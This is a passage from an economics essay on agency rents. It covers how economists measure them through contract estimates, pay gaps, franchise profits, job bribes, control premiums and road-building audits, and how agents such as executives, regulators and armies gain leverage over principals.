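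Such estimates depend on how much the economist assumes executives dislike risk. Suppose the grower's contract pays him 17.25 for a good crop and charges him 9 for a failed one. The true value of $\rho$, which measures his dislike of risk, is 0.02, and the risk premium is 1. From the same contract, an economist who assumed 0.01 would calculate a premium of about 0.5, and one who assumed 0.04 would calculate about 2. Each value of $\rho$ fits the pay exactly once the economist adjusts the grower's unseen effort cost and outside option to match.

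Gayle and Miller (2012) show that real pay data have the same limitation. In their models, an economist who knows the executive's risk aversion can work out everything else from data on profits and pay. But assuming that shareholders maximise profit only narrows the range of possible values for risk aversion. Gayle and Miller also compare a model in which the firm can independently verify accounting information with one in which the executive has private information and the firm cannot verify the accounts. The same pay can therefore imply different costs, depending on what the economist assumes shareholders could check.

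Assuming that the participation constraint binds can also hide a rent. Suppose the owner, out of generosity, gave the grower 3 more after either kind of crop. The grower would now earn a rent, but an economist using the standard model would conclude that his outside option had improved. The economist would make the same mistake if executives influenced their own pay. To detect the rent, the economist would need separate evidence of what the agent could earn elsewhere.

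### If the contract was not the best one

The main objection to structural estimates is that many of them assume the contract is optimal. Suppose the baker misjudged the millers' costs when she offered 24 for 8 tonnes or 16 for 4, and that their true costs were 1 and 3 a tonne. A low-cost miller would still take the large order, earning a rent of 16, and a high-cost miller would still take the small one, earning 4. An economist who assumed that the baker had chosen her best offers would report rents of 8 and 0. If the two types were equally common, the economist would estimate the average rent at 4 instead of 10.

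The objection is strongest when the principal is a public body. Gagnepain writes that regulators may not use the contracts that theory recommends, because of political constraints, tight budgets and lobbying. Economists also can't test whether a contract was optimal using an estimate that assumes it was.

One reply is to test the model against others. Wolak's comparison favoured the model with private information. Gagnepain and Ivaldi similarly found that their model described the networks' costs much better than a standard cost function with no hidden effort. These results are good evidence that private information matters, but only weak evidence that regulation is optimal. Both of Wolak's models assume that the regulator chooses the best policy, so comparing them couldn't have shown otherwise.

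Gagnepain and Ivaldi respond by taking the contracts as given and assuming only that operators act in their own interest. But to estimate the extra social cost of tax money, they infer it from fares, which requires assuming that authorities set fares to maximise welfare. They defend this assumption by noting that their average estimate of 0.40 falls within the range of 0.15 to 0.50 that is usual in countries with efficient tax systems. That range is so wide that many authorities that set fares for other reasons would also fall within it.

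A third approach uses a change in the contract. *The provision of wage incentives* (2020) applies it to the pay of interviewers, and shows that it could extend to regulated firms and to sellers who charge different customers different prices. Suppose an interviewer completes 5 interviews a day at 10 each, and 6 a day after the rate rises to 12. He could have carried on with 5 and earned 10 more than before, so he must be at least 10 better off. He can't be more than 12 better off, because he would then have preferred 6 interviews to 5 even at the old rate. His rent has risen by between 10 and 12 a day. This holds even if neither rate was a sensible one for his employer to pay, as long as his costs and outside option stayed the same.

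An economist can also set limits on the level of a rent from choices alone, without assuming anything about why the baker made her offers. A miller who takes the large order must have a cost of at most 2 a tonne, since otherwise he would prefer the small one, so his rent is at least 8. A miller who takes the small order has a cost between 2 and 4, so his rent is between 0 and 8. These limits include the true rents of 16 and 4 that the optimal-contract method missed, but to calculate them the economist must know that the millers' outside option is zero. To find the baker's agency loss, the economist would also need to know what the flour is worth to her.

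## Can rents be measured by comparing pay, prices and audits?

An economist can look for a rent directly, without modeling a whole contract. Workers in one industry may earn more than similar workers elsewhere, a restaurant owner may make more than his time and money would earn in another business, an applicant may pay to get a post, or a road may contain less gravel than a village paid for. Before counting any of these amounts as an agency rent, the economist has to check that it is a net gain to the agent and that he gets it because of something the principal can't see.

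### Pay gaps between similar workers

A natural estimate of a worker's outside option is what similar people earn in another job. Fast-food restaurants allow a close comparison, because the work is much the same whoever owns the outlet. A chain runs some restaurants itself, with salaried managers. Franchisees run others under the chain's name, pay it a royalty of around 5 percent of sales, and keep what remains after costs. A franchisee has more to gain than a salaried manager from catching idle employees, because the money saved is his own. If workers are harder to watch at company-owned outlets, the efficiency-wage theory predicts that they will earn more there.

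Krueger (1991), in *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, found such a gap in two sets of data. Assistant and shift managers earned 9 percent more at company-owned outlets than at franchised ones, and full-time crew earned 2 percent more. Pay also rose faster with length of service at company-owned outlets. The larger gap for managers fits the theory, since shift managers can watch the crew but may have no supervisor on site themselves.

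Even if the whole pay gap comes from monitoring, it measures only the difference between two rents. In the earlier example of Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a firm that took five months on average to catch a shirker had to leave each worker a rent of 50. If the company is that slow and a franchisee takes half as long, the franchisee has to leave a rent of only 25, so the comparison measures only 25 of the company worker's 50. That difference may also be hard to detect in payroll data. If 2 percent of workers leave each month, the average job lasts 50 months, so a difference of 25 amounts to a pay gap of only 0.5 a month.

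The gap would overstate the rent if company-owned outlets attracted slightly better managers or expected more of them, or if franchisees hired less productive staff or broke minimum-wage rules more often. Pay also rises faster at company-owned outlets, so if newcomers earn less there than they would at a franchise, part of their later pay only makes up for the lower starting pay. Krueger's results are therefore better evidence that monitoring affects pay than of how large the rent is.

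The gap in finance is much larger. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, Philippon and Reshef (2012) followed American pay from 1909 to 2006. They calculated what finance workers would have earned if employers had rewarded their extra education at the usual rate, and compared this with their actual pay. In 1933 the excess was 42 percent of the average wage outside finance, and in 2005 it was 51 percent. In 1980 finance workers earned 3 percent less than the calculated amount.

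Finance may have paid more because it hired abler people. Philippon and Reshef tested this by comparing the same person's pay inside and outside finance over two consecutive years. For 2001–2005, this gave a premium of only about 6 percent. But the method relies on the few people who change industry. When a survey clerk records the wrong industry for someone, the data show a change of job with no change in pay, which pulls the estimate toward zero. If the survey misclassifies 2 percent of people, the corrected premium is about 16 percent. A comparison of different people with similar education and experience gave slightly more than 20 percent for 2000. Both figures are probably too low, because the survey doesn't record the full pay of the highest earners.

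Some of the premium compensates workers for risk. Philippon and Reshef estimate that finance jobs became less secure than other jobs, which could justify about 6 percentage points of extra pay. Pay in finance also became more variable and rose more steeply over a career. A risk-averse worker who spends his whole income each year would value such a career at less than its average pay. In 1991–2005, he would have been indifferent between the two careers if the starting wage in finance had been 15.5 percent lower than elsewhere. It was actually 9 to 16 percent higher. That leaves 24 to 31 percent unexplained, or about half of the 50 percent premium.

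Like the estimates from executives' contracts, this result depends on how much workers are assumed to dislike risk. Philippon and Reshef's figures use a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. They also report results for a coefficient of 3, which puts the indifference wage 8.7 percent below the wage elsewhere and shrinks the unexplained part to between 17 and 24 percent. But people can save in good years, so risk probably matters less to them than the calculation assumes.

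Comparing the same person in two jobs controls for ability that every industry rewards equally, but not for talent that is especially valuable in finance. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2023), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, examined talent directly, using Swedish administrative records that include measures of individual ability. They found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, either on average or at the top. In the 2018 version, they also concluded that a changing return to talent couldn't account for the rise in finance pay, and that finance workers were capturing rising rents.

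Those rents need not be agency rents. A bank that faces little competition may share its profits with employees who bargain well, even if it can see everything they do. Their pay would look the same in either case. Philippon and Reshef lean toward hidden action combined with limited liability. They suggest that more complex jobs made the problem worse, which is also Biais and Landier's explanation. They also show that pay rose after deregulation, but this fits both explanations, since deregulation could have made finance workers harder to monitor or given firms larger profits to share. The Swedish evidence makes talent a less likely explanation for the high pay, but it doesn't settle which kind of rent is responsible.

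### Profits left to franchisees

The franchised restaurants in Krueger's comparison also involve rents, because a franchisee is himself an agent of the chain. A franchisee who cuts corners keeps all of the savings, but other restaurants with the same name bear part of the damage because customers blame the brand for a bad meal. The chain can threaten to end his contract, but the threat deters him only if he earns more from the restaurant than he could elsewhere.

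Kaufmann and Lafontaine (1994), in *Costs of Control*, used financial data to estimate the rents McDonald's left to its franchisees. They distinguish ex post rents, which a franchisee earns once he is in business, from ex ante rents, which he can expect before he buys in. Ex post rents are larger by the amount he has to sink to get started, including the entry fee. The ex ante rent corresponds to the agency rent as defined here, while the ex post rent also includes a quasi-rent. They put the present value of the ex ante rents at around $300,000 to $455,000 in 1982 dollars.

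An owner's incentive to stay honest depends on his ex post rent, not his ex ante rent. Suppose a restaurant will bring its owner $450,000 more than he could earn elsewhere, and he has to sink $100,000 to open it. His ex post rent is $450,000 and his ex ante rent is $350,000. If cutting corners saves him $60,000 a year and the chain takes five years on average to notice, he must stand to lose at least $300,000 to stay honest, by the same reasoning as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model. His ex post rent is more than that. The chain could take his entire ex ante rent by raising the fee another $350,000 without weakening this incentive, just as an upfront fee didn't make the orchard grower careless.

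Kaufmann and Lafontaine argue that McDonald's doesn't charge so much because its franchisees don't have the money.

This is a fairly clear case of an agency rent. McDonald's has market power, but that alone wouldn't explain why it gives some of the profit to franchisees. The rent also isn't a wage for the franchisee's labour, provided the calculation accounts for what he could have earned elsewhere.

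That allowance is hard to estimate. Suppose a restaurant makes $50,000 a year more than its owner could earn in another business, for twenty years. The present value is about $426,000 at an interest rate of 10 percent and $623,000 at 5 percent. If the owner could have earned $10,000 a year more elsewhere than the economist assumed, the lower figure falls by about $85,000. An unusually skilled owner may have earned no rent, because his skill would have been worth just as much in another business. The estimate also covers only one very successful chain, so it is weak evidence of how much other franchisors leave to their franchisees.

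### What people pay for a position

If McDonald's sold each restaurant for its full value, the franchisees' later profits would look just as large in the accounts, but the franchisees would have no ex ante rent. The sale price would then measure what the position had been worth.

Let $V$ be the expected value of a position to an applicant, beyond his outside option and before he pays for it. If he pays a price $P$, his remaining rent is

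$$R = V - P.$$

A sensible applicant won't pay more than $V$. If many equally suitable applicants have enough cash, competition pushes the price up to $V$, which reveals the full value of the position but leaves the buyer no net gain. If the buyer is short of cash, like the orchard grower who had only 4, the payment shows only that the job is worth at least that much.

Weaver (2021), in *Jobs for Sale*, collected data on bribes for jobs in a developing country's health bureaucracy. The people who got the jobs had paid an average of 17 months' salary. At an interest rate of 10 percent, this is equivalent to giving up about a sixth of each month's pay for twenty years, or more than a third for five years. People who paid that much must have expected the job to be considerably better than their alternatives.

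The bribes probably understate the value of the jobs. The Center for Global Development's summary of Weaver's work describes the allocation as resembling a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays his own bid. Bidders in such an auction offer less than the job is worth to them, and those short of cash may offer even less. Weaver reports in *Online Appendix for Jobs for Sale* that wealthier applicants were more likely to get a supervisor's job. This is consistent with poorer applicants lacking the cash to bid more, but wealthier applicants might also have wanted the job more.

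An official who sells a post keeps the bribe, whereas the entrance fee in Becker and Stigler's scheme goes to the employer. The government still pays the full salary, so the rent moves from the new employee to the official who hired him. The official can take it because he is also an agent, and his superiors either can't see or don't stop what he does.

The price of a job also doesn't show how well the buyer will do it. Weaver found that the observable quality of the people hired was similar to what hiring on merit would have produced. Services were good where wealthier applicants were also better candidates, as they usually were in this bureaucracy, and poor where they were worse. Two posts could therefore sell for the same bribe even if one caused a large efficiency loss and the other none.

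A controlling shareholder makes decisions on behalf of the other shareholders and can use his position to hire relatives, trade with his own businesses, or enjoy the prestige of running the company. His shares pay the same dividend as any others. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* explains that the extra price per share a buyer pays for a controlling block therefore reflects the benefits that only the controlling shareholder receives.

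Suppose a company has 100 shares that trade at 10 each, and a buyer pays 14 each for a controlling block of 35. The buyer pays 140 more than the market price, so control is worth 14 percent of the company's equity value of 1,000. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, found the same average in 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. Country values ranged from −4 to +65 percent, and were higher where capital markets were less developed and ownership was more concentrated. An earlier version of the study found the same average and range in 412 sales between 1990 and 2000. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that control was worth significantly less in 1999–2007, so 14 percent may be too high for later years.

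Some of the premium may not come at other shareholders' expense. Part of it may be for prestige, which takes nothing from them. If the buyer is expected to run the company better and the market price doesn't yet reflect this, part of the premium is for an improvement that all shareholders will share. The measure can also understate the benefits of control. Some of its values are negative, but a buyer who can ignore these benefits shouldn't value them at less than zero. The price may be low for other reasons, such as a seller who badly needs cash or the difficulty of reselling a large block.

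It is also hard to tell who ends up with the rent. A buyer who pays 140 for private benefits worth 140 gains nothing from them. The seller receives the money, but he may have bought control at a similar price. The founder may not have gained either, because if the first outside investors expected him to take private benefits, they would have paid less for their shares, as in Jensen and Meckling's example of the owner who buys thicker carpets. The premium is therefore better evidence that control brings private benefits than of how much any particular shareholder gained or lost.

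### Money missing from a budget

Bribes and share prices show what a position is worth to the agent, while an audit traces where the principal's money went.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were each about to build a road with public money. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes at random places in each one to measure the sand, rock and gravel. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with the village's accounts and found that about 24 percent of the spending was missing.

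In villages that didn't expect an audit, almost all the missing money was hidden by overstating quantities. The prices in the accounts were close to market prices, but the villages had claimed more material and labour than the engineers could find. An official can easily look up the price of gravel, but he can't see how much of it is in a finished road. The village teams took money where the principal had the least information, as agency theory would predict.

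Olken also ran an experiment in which he told randomly chosen villages, before construction began, that the government audit agency would definitely inspect their project. The usual chance was about 4 percent. The missing share was 19 percent in these villages and 28 percent in the others. Most of his estimates of the effect are between 8 and 9 percentage points, although one calculation for the roads alone gives slightly less than 5. Olken concludes that the audits were worth their cost.

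This difference is more reliable than the average of 24 percent. Some sand blows off the truck and some gravel sinks into the ground even when everyone is honest, so Olken built four short roads to measure these normal losses. If his allowance for them is too small, he has overstated the theft everywhere, but the error is about the same in audited and unaudited villages and largely cancels out of the comparison.

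The missing money still doesn't equal the village team's rent. An average project cost about $8,900, so roughly $2,000 was missing. Suppose that $300 of this was gravel that had been lost rather than stolen, and that suppliers kept $500 for writing false receipts. That would leave the team $1,200. If its members would have paid $200 to avoid the risk of exposure, their gain would be $1,000, or half the missing amount. It would be smaller still if their official fee, which averaged about $50 each for the whole project, didn't cover the value of their time.

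Audits can't measure gains that never pass through the budget. Olken found that the teams gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors didn't check family ties, so hiring relatives was a safer way to benefit from the project than taking money. The teams' gains therefore probably fell by less than the missing money did, and counting only the money would overstate how much the audits reduced rents.

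The village can also lose more than the amount missing. If a team steals $500 worth of rock and this makes the road wash away a year earlier, the villagers lose a year's use of the road as well as the rock. Only the $500 can be part of the team's gain, and the rest is an efficiency loss.

Even when an audit was certain, 19 percent of the money was missing. The auditors found at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most problems were administrative, such as a missing receipt or a purchase without written offers from suppliers. Such problems looked suspicious but didn't prove theft. In terms of Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, Olken raised the chance of an inspection to 100 percent, but the chance of catching and punishing a dishonest team rose by much less.

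He also tried letting the villagers monitor the projects, by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the teams explained their spending. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Materials made up about three quarters of the spending, so the invitations had little effect overall. Workers had a personal reason to check their wages, but a villager who checked the gravel would have done the work alone while everyone shared the benefit.

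The table compares the four approaches. The findings are in different units and come from very different settings, so they can't be ranked by size.

| Method | What it measures | Main bias | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay gaps | Extra pay compared with similar workers in another job | Too high if the better-paid workers are abler or their jobs are less pleasant; too low if the other job also carries a rent | 2 to 9 percent in fast food (Krueger); 24 to 31 percent in finance after allowing for risk (Philippon and Reshef) |
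| Profits left to the agent | Present value of profit beyond outside earnings and entry costs | Wrong in either direction if the economist misjudges outside earnings or the interest rate | $300,000 to $455,000 in 1982 dollars at McDonald's (Kaufmann and Lafontaine) |
| Price of a position | Expected value of the position before the buyer pays for it | Too low if buyers lack cash or hold back in their bids; too high as a measure of the rent the buyer keeps | 17 months' salary for a health job (Weaver); 14 percent of equity value for control of a company (Dyck and Zingales) |
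| Audits | Reported spending minus estimated real spending | Too high if it includes waste or other people's shares; too low if the agent also gains outside the budget | 24 percent missing on average, and about 8 points less with a certain audit (Olken) |

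## How does an agent gain influence over its principal?

Real agents often change the terms they work under, whereas in the standard models the principal sets the terms and the agent can only respond to them. Agents buy off the people who check their work, make themselves hard to replace, influence whoever sets their pay, or hold so much power that nobody can make them obey. Buying off a supervisor makes sense only for an agent who already earns a rent, but the other methods can create one.

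### Buying the supervisor

Suppose the baker hires an inspector to look into the miller's costs. If the costs are low, the inspector finds proof half the time. He can hide proof but can't forge it. If the baker sees the proof, he pays only the miller's exact cost, and the miller loses his rent. The miller would therefore pay the inspector up to the full rent to hide the proof, but would have no reason to offer a bribe if he had no rent to lose.

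Part of a bribe usually goes to waste, because the inspector risks prosecution and an expensive dinner is worth less to the guest than to the restaurant. Let $k$ be the share of a bribe's cost that reaches the inspector as a benefit. To make honesty pay, the baker has to offer a reward for proof of at least $k$ times the miller's rent. That rent is $2q$ if she orders $q$ tonnes from a high-cost miller, so she chooses $q$ to maximise

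$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(6q-\tfrac{q^2}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{4}(2q)-\tfrac{1}{4}\,k\,(2q).$$

The first term is the expected surplus from a high-cost miller. The second is the expected rent of a low-cost miller whom the inspector fails to catch, and the third is the expected reward. The best order is $5-k$ tonnes.

| Share of a bribe that reaches the inspector | Tonnes ordered from a high-cost miller | Miller's expected rent | Inspector's expected reward | Expected efficiency loss | Baker keeps |
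|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 22.25 |
| Half | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 21.06 |
| All | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| No inspector | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The table leaves out the inspector's salary. When bribes are perfectly efficient, the baker gains nothing from the inspector, no matter how often the inspector finds proof, because she has to pay as much for the proof as she saves on what she pays the miller.

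Tirole introduced this kind of three-level model in 1986. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied it to a regulated monopoly, with Congress as the principal and a regulatory agency as the supervisor. Congress responds to the threat of bribery by rewarding the agency for evidence and by reducing the rent that the firm would pay bribes to protect. To reduce that rent, Congress gives a high-cost firm weaker incentives to cut costs and accepts lower output. An efficient firm that the agency hasn't caught therefore earns less than it would if bribery were impossible. The miller's expected rent similarly falls from 2.5 to 2 as bribes become more efficient.

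In this model, the agency never takes bribes because Congress always gives it enough incentive to stay honest. Doing so leads to higher prices and weaker incentives, so keeping a regulator honest may be costly even when it has no record of misconduct.

Other people may also want the inspector to hide evidence. Suppose the inspector is equally likely to find proof of either cost, and the mill's neighbours dislike its noise. The baker orders 6 tonnes from a high-cost miller if she has proof of his costs but only 4 if she doesn't, so the neighbours would pay the inspector to hide that proof. The baker can weaken their motive by ordering a little less with proof and a little more without, but the larger order without proof raises a low-cost miller's rent. Laffont and Tirole find the same effect with environmentalists, whose influence increases the polluting firm's rent as long as Congress can't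 do without the firm's product. Consumers who want high output have no such influence, since hiding evidence could only reduce output.

Laffont and Tirole regard cash bribes as less common than the hope of a future job in the industry. They quote a former American assistant secretary of defense's warning that officers who were too strict with contractors might hurt their chances of a second career. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) write in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that such job offers appear to be widespread in developed countries. Firms also hire former regulators for their expertise, so the prevalence of these offers doesn't prove that they change officials' decisions.

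An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how auditors were paid, but it does show that how truthfully they report depends on their incentives.

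The model may make collusion look too easy, because it assumes the firm knows what evidence the agency has found. A firm that doesn't know this might pay for silence when there is nothing to hide. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with workers, provided the collusion is wasteful and takes place under asymmetric information. Tightening the rules in response to every threat of collusion may therefore make things worse.

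But the miller can also pay the inspector not to look at all. If half of each bribe reaches the inspector, a low-cost miller's rent is 9 and the reward for proof is 4.5. An inspection would cost the miller 4.5 on average, so he would pay up to 4.5 to avoid it, and 2.25 would reach the inspector. An honest inspection brings the inspector the same expected reward, so if inspecting takes any effort, he would rather take the bribe unless the baker raises the reward. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) shows that the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

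### Becoming hard to replace

A secretary can become hard to replace by organising the files so that nobody else can find anything. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, use this example to introduce their theory that chief executives can make themselves hard to replace through the way they invest shareholders' money.

In one example, a railway company has spare cash that it should pay out as dividends. If its chief executive is the best available person to run a railway, he will want to spend the cash on the railway instead. Once he has done so, more of the company's value depends on him, and he can demand more pay. Firing him would not recover the money, so the board compares only the company's future earnings with and without him.

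Suppose an investment of $I$ million dollars earns $20\sqrt{I}$ million under the present manager and $19\sqrt{I}$ million under the best replacement. The manager owns 4 percent of the company and can bargain for half of the extra profit he brings. The company's value, after the cost of the investment but before his pay, is highest when he invests 100 million. That value is then 100 million, and his pay is 5 million. But the manager does best for himself by investing 256 million, which raises his pay to 8 million and lowers the company's value to 64 million. After the loss on his own shares, he gains about 1.4 million, and the other shareholders lose about 37 million.

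Almost all of that loss is waste, which supports Shleifer and Vishny's warning that managers can cause enormous inefficiency in pursuit of small rents. Executive pay may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of entrenchment. A manager who owned 20 percent of the company would invest only 121 million and reduce its value by 1 million.

The board might prevent this if it could recognise the bad investments, but that is often hard even afterwards. Shleifer and Vishny point out that several years after an acquisition, directors may still be unable to tell whether the company paid 10 percent too much.

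A manager can also make the company depend on his personal promises. Employees may accept low pay now because they trust him to promote them later, and a replacement might not honour the promise. Shleifer and Vishny mention Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. They use such personal ties to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive suddenly dies, even though firing him would have hurt shareholders. A fired executive can take his business relationships with him, but if he dies, the company may keep many of them without having to pay him.

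As evidence, Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which companies lost market value when they announced acquisitions. They expect managers of struggling companies to overpay most, because those managers have the most reason to move into a business where they would look better than a replacement. But managers may instead overpay simply because they enjoy running large companies. Shleifer and Vishny admit that this explanation would be extremely difficult to rule out, since it can account for anything a manager chooses to do.

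Their theory also offers a reason why head offices often limit how much their divisions can invest, and even reject projects that would earn more than the cost of capital. This practice stops some entrenching investments, but also some good ones. Generous severance pay is another remedy, because a manager who would be comfortable after losing his job has less reason to make himself indispensable.

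A chief executive may also weaken the board that supervises him. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models how he bargains with the directors over who will fill vacancies. His bargaining power comes from how able he seems compared with possible successors, which depends on his past performance. A successful executive can therefore get a less independent board, which will monitor him less. The directors make these concessions to keep someone they value, so he doesn't have to deceive anyone.

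*CEO-Board Dynamics* tests this prediction on American data from 1920 to 2011. Boards become more independent when a new chief executive takes over and less independent the longer he stays, especially if the company does well. Hermalin and Weisbach predicted this pattern, but the effect of tenure is economically small. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, a survey by Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), reports that a board's composition is related to decisions about acquisitions, executive pay and replacing the chief executive, but not to the company's overall performance. The lack of a link to performance is hard to interpret if good performance itself makes boards less independent, because it could hide any harm that followed.

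Entrenchment can also benefit shareholders. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* argues that it makes a promise of deferred pay credible. A manager won't work hard now for a reward due in ten years if the company can easily dismiss him in the ninth. Giving him some control over his own position protects that reward. This argument justifies protection that shareholders agree to in advance, but not spending 256 million on a railway that needs 100 million.

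### Influencing one's own pay

Directors are supposed to bargain with the chief executive on behalf of shareholders. In *Pay without Performance* (2004), Bebchuk and Fried argue that they often don't, because he can influence whether they keep their seats and they bear little of the cost of overpaying him. The risk of public outrage is the main limit on his pay. He therefore prefers pay that attracts little attention, such as generous pensions, even if a plain salary would cost shareholders less. His extra pay is an agency rent if he receives it because shareholders can't see or control how the board bargains.

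Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested one version of this view in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* An oil company's profits rise with the price of oil, which its chief executive doesn't control. If shareholders used pay only to encourage effort, they would remove the effect of the oil price, since it isn't evidence of how hard the executive worked. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that pay rose as much with profits due to luck as with profits in general. They got similar results when the luck came from exchange rates or industry-wide conditions.

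A well-run board might also pay for luck. When the price of oil is high, rival companies may offer more for experienced oil executives, which improves those executives' outside options. Bertrand and Mullainathan's "Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?" therefore compared companies with different boards and found that better-governed ones paid less for luck. Having a large shareholder on the board made a particular difference. Rival offers alone would not obviously explain this, although companies with large shareholders may differ in other ways too.

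In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier explain high CEO pay without assuming that boards fail. In their model, companies compete for executives, and talent is worth more in a larger company because it affects more money. A manager who can raise the value of a $100 billion company by 0.02 percent is worth $20 million more to it than one who can't. If all large companies double in value, competition makes them pay twice as much for the same talent.

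Gabaix and Landier calculate that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent. Differences this small can account for very large differences in pay. Chief executives' pay at large American companies rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as did the companies' market value, so company growth can account for the whole increase. Gayle and Miller also linked the rise to company growth, but they argued that growth raised pay by making conflicts of interest costlier rather than through competition for talent.

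If Gabaix and Landier are right, most of a star executive's gain comes from the scarcity of his talent, so it isn't an agency rent. He would still earn it if shareholders could see everything he did. In the managerial-power view, the gain would disappear if shareholders had full information and did the bargaining themselves.

Neither company size nor managerial power easily explains the longer history of executive pay. *Executive Compensation* (Frydman and Saks, 2010) tracks the pay of top American executives from 1936 to 2005 and finds that it was almost flat from the late 1940s to the 1970s, although companies grew considerably. Company size can therefore explain the later rise only if something else also changed, such as how easily executives could move between companies. Proponents of the managerial-power view would have to explain why executives didn't also use their influence over boards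 to raise their pay between the late 1940s and the 1970s.

The two explanations can both be true, because the evidence about luck concerns how pay varies from year to year, while Gabaix and Landier mainly explain its average level. The market could set an executive's average pay at 10 million dollars while a friendly board rewards him when the oil price rises. The case for managerial power is therefore stronger for the form of pay than for its level. But the market explanation relies on a difference in talent worth 0.016 percent of a company's value, which nobody can measure directly. Gabaix and Landier infer that figure from pay by assuming that the market sets pay, so it can't be used to show that the market does.

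### Holding force or office

Laffont and Martimort assume that a court enforces the contract, but no court can punish an army that has just taken over the country. A ruler therefore has to make obeying worth more to the army than seizing power, even if the soldiers would have served for much less.

Suppose a ruler will collect 100 this year if she survives any revolts. A small army gives her a 60 percent chance of surviving and a large one a 90 percent chance. Suppose also that either army would serve for a total wage of 10. If armies always obeyed, she would choose the large one, which would leave her 80 on average instead of 50. But suppose a successful coup would be worth 80 to the army and a failed one nothing. The small army's coup would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding and the large army's a 60 percent chance, so to keep them loyal she has to pay the small army at least 16 and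 the large one at least 48. She now expects to keep 44 with the small army and 42 with the large one, so she chooses the small one.

The small army's rent is 6, and the large one's would have been 38. Both arise because no authority could punish a successful coup. They don't depend on hidden costs or hidden effort, so they aren't agency rents in the strict sense.

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) analyse this problem in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*. An unelected elite that relies on repression needs a strong army, and has to keep it loyal with high wages and favourable policies. If the elite can't or won't pay enough, the army may take power. A new democracy that inherits a strong army is in a worse position, because the soldiers expect the government to cut the army once it is safe to do so, and so have a reason to seize power before that happens. Natural resources make coups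 against democracies more likely by increasing what there is to seize. In the example above, if oil raised the value of a coup from 80 to 120, the cost of keeping either army loyal would rise by half.

Some evidence suggests that money affects soldiers' loyalty. Leon (2014), in *Loyalty for Sale?*, found that coups were more likely where military spending was a smaller share of national income. But military spending pays for tanks as well as wages, so it is only a rough measure of what soldiers gain. Singh (2014), in *Seizing Power*, argues that the outcome of a coup depends mainly on coordination, because officers want to be on the winning side and so do what they expect the others to do. If so, even a well-paid army might abandon a ruler who seemed likely to fall, and a badly paid one might stay loyal because nobody expected a plot to succeed. High pay could still make officers less willing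 to start a coup.

Ministers often know enough to threaten a ruler, even though they don't command armies. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) uses this to explain why dictators so often appoint mediocre people. A capable minister is better at judging which of the ruler's enemies could win, so he knows when to change sides.

Suppose an enemy, who is equally likely to be strong or weak, asks a minister to betray the ruler. If the enemy is strong, the betrayal succeeds and the minister gains 30. If the enemy is weak, it fails and the ruler punishes him, which costs him 50. If he refuses, the ruler survives in either case. A minister who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones would lose 10 on average by betraying her, so he stays loyal. A minister who always can will betray her to every strong enemy. If he judges correctly with probability $a$, he will join an enemy who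 looks strong when

$$30a > 50(1-a),$$

which means when he is right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

The ruler can employ a somewhat more capable minister by threatening a harsher punishment. But no punishment will deter a minister who is certain she will fall, because she won't be there to carry it out. She could instead promise him 30 for his loyalty, but once the enemy has gone, she has little reason to pay. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to give up competence for loyalty.

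Mattingly (2024), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, finds a similar trade-off in promotions in the Chinese army. Leaders favoured officers with personal ties to them when they faced threats at home, and more experienced officers when they faced threats from abroad. This fits the theory, although a personal tie isn't a perfect measure of loyalty. A leader may also promote people he knows because he can judge their ability better.

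In *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (2015), Myerson considers governors who could profit from corruption or rebellion. If a governor could gain 50 by rebelling, the ruler has to promise him a future worth at least 50 to keep him loyal. That promise is a debt, and she can escape it by accusing him of treason and appointing someone else, who might pay her for the post. But if the governor expects her to get rid of him this way, the promise no longer keeps him loyal.

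An employer who holds a worker's bond faces the same temptation. In Myerson's account, a ruler can overcome it only if she needs the support of her other high officials, and they can see how she treats each of them and abandon her if she cheats one. This limits her power, but she benefits because her promises become credible. Here again, some entrenchment of the agent can be in the principal's interest.

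### When a more capable agent is worse for the principal

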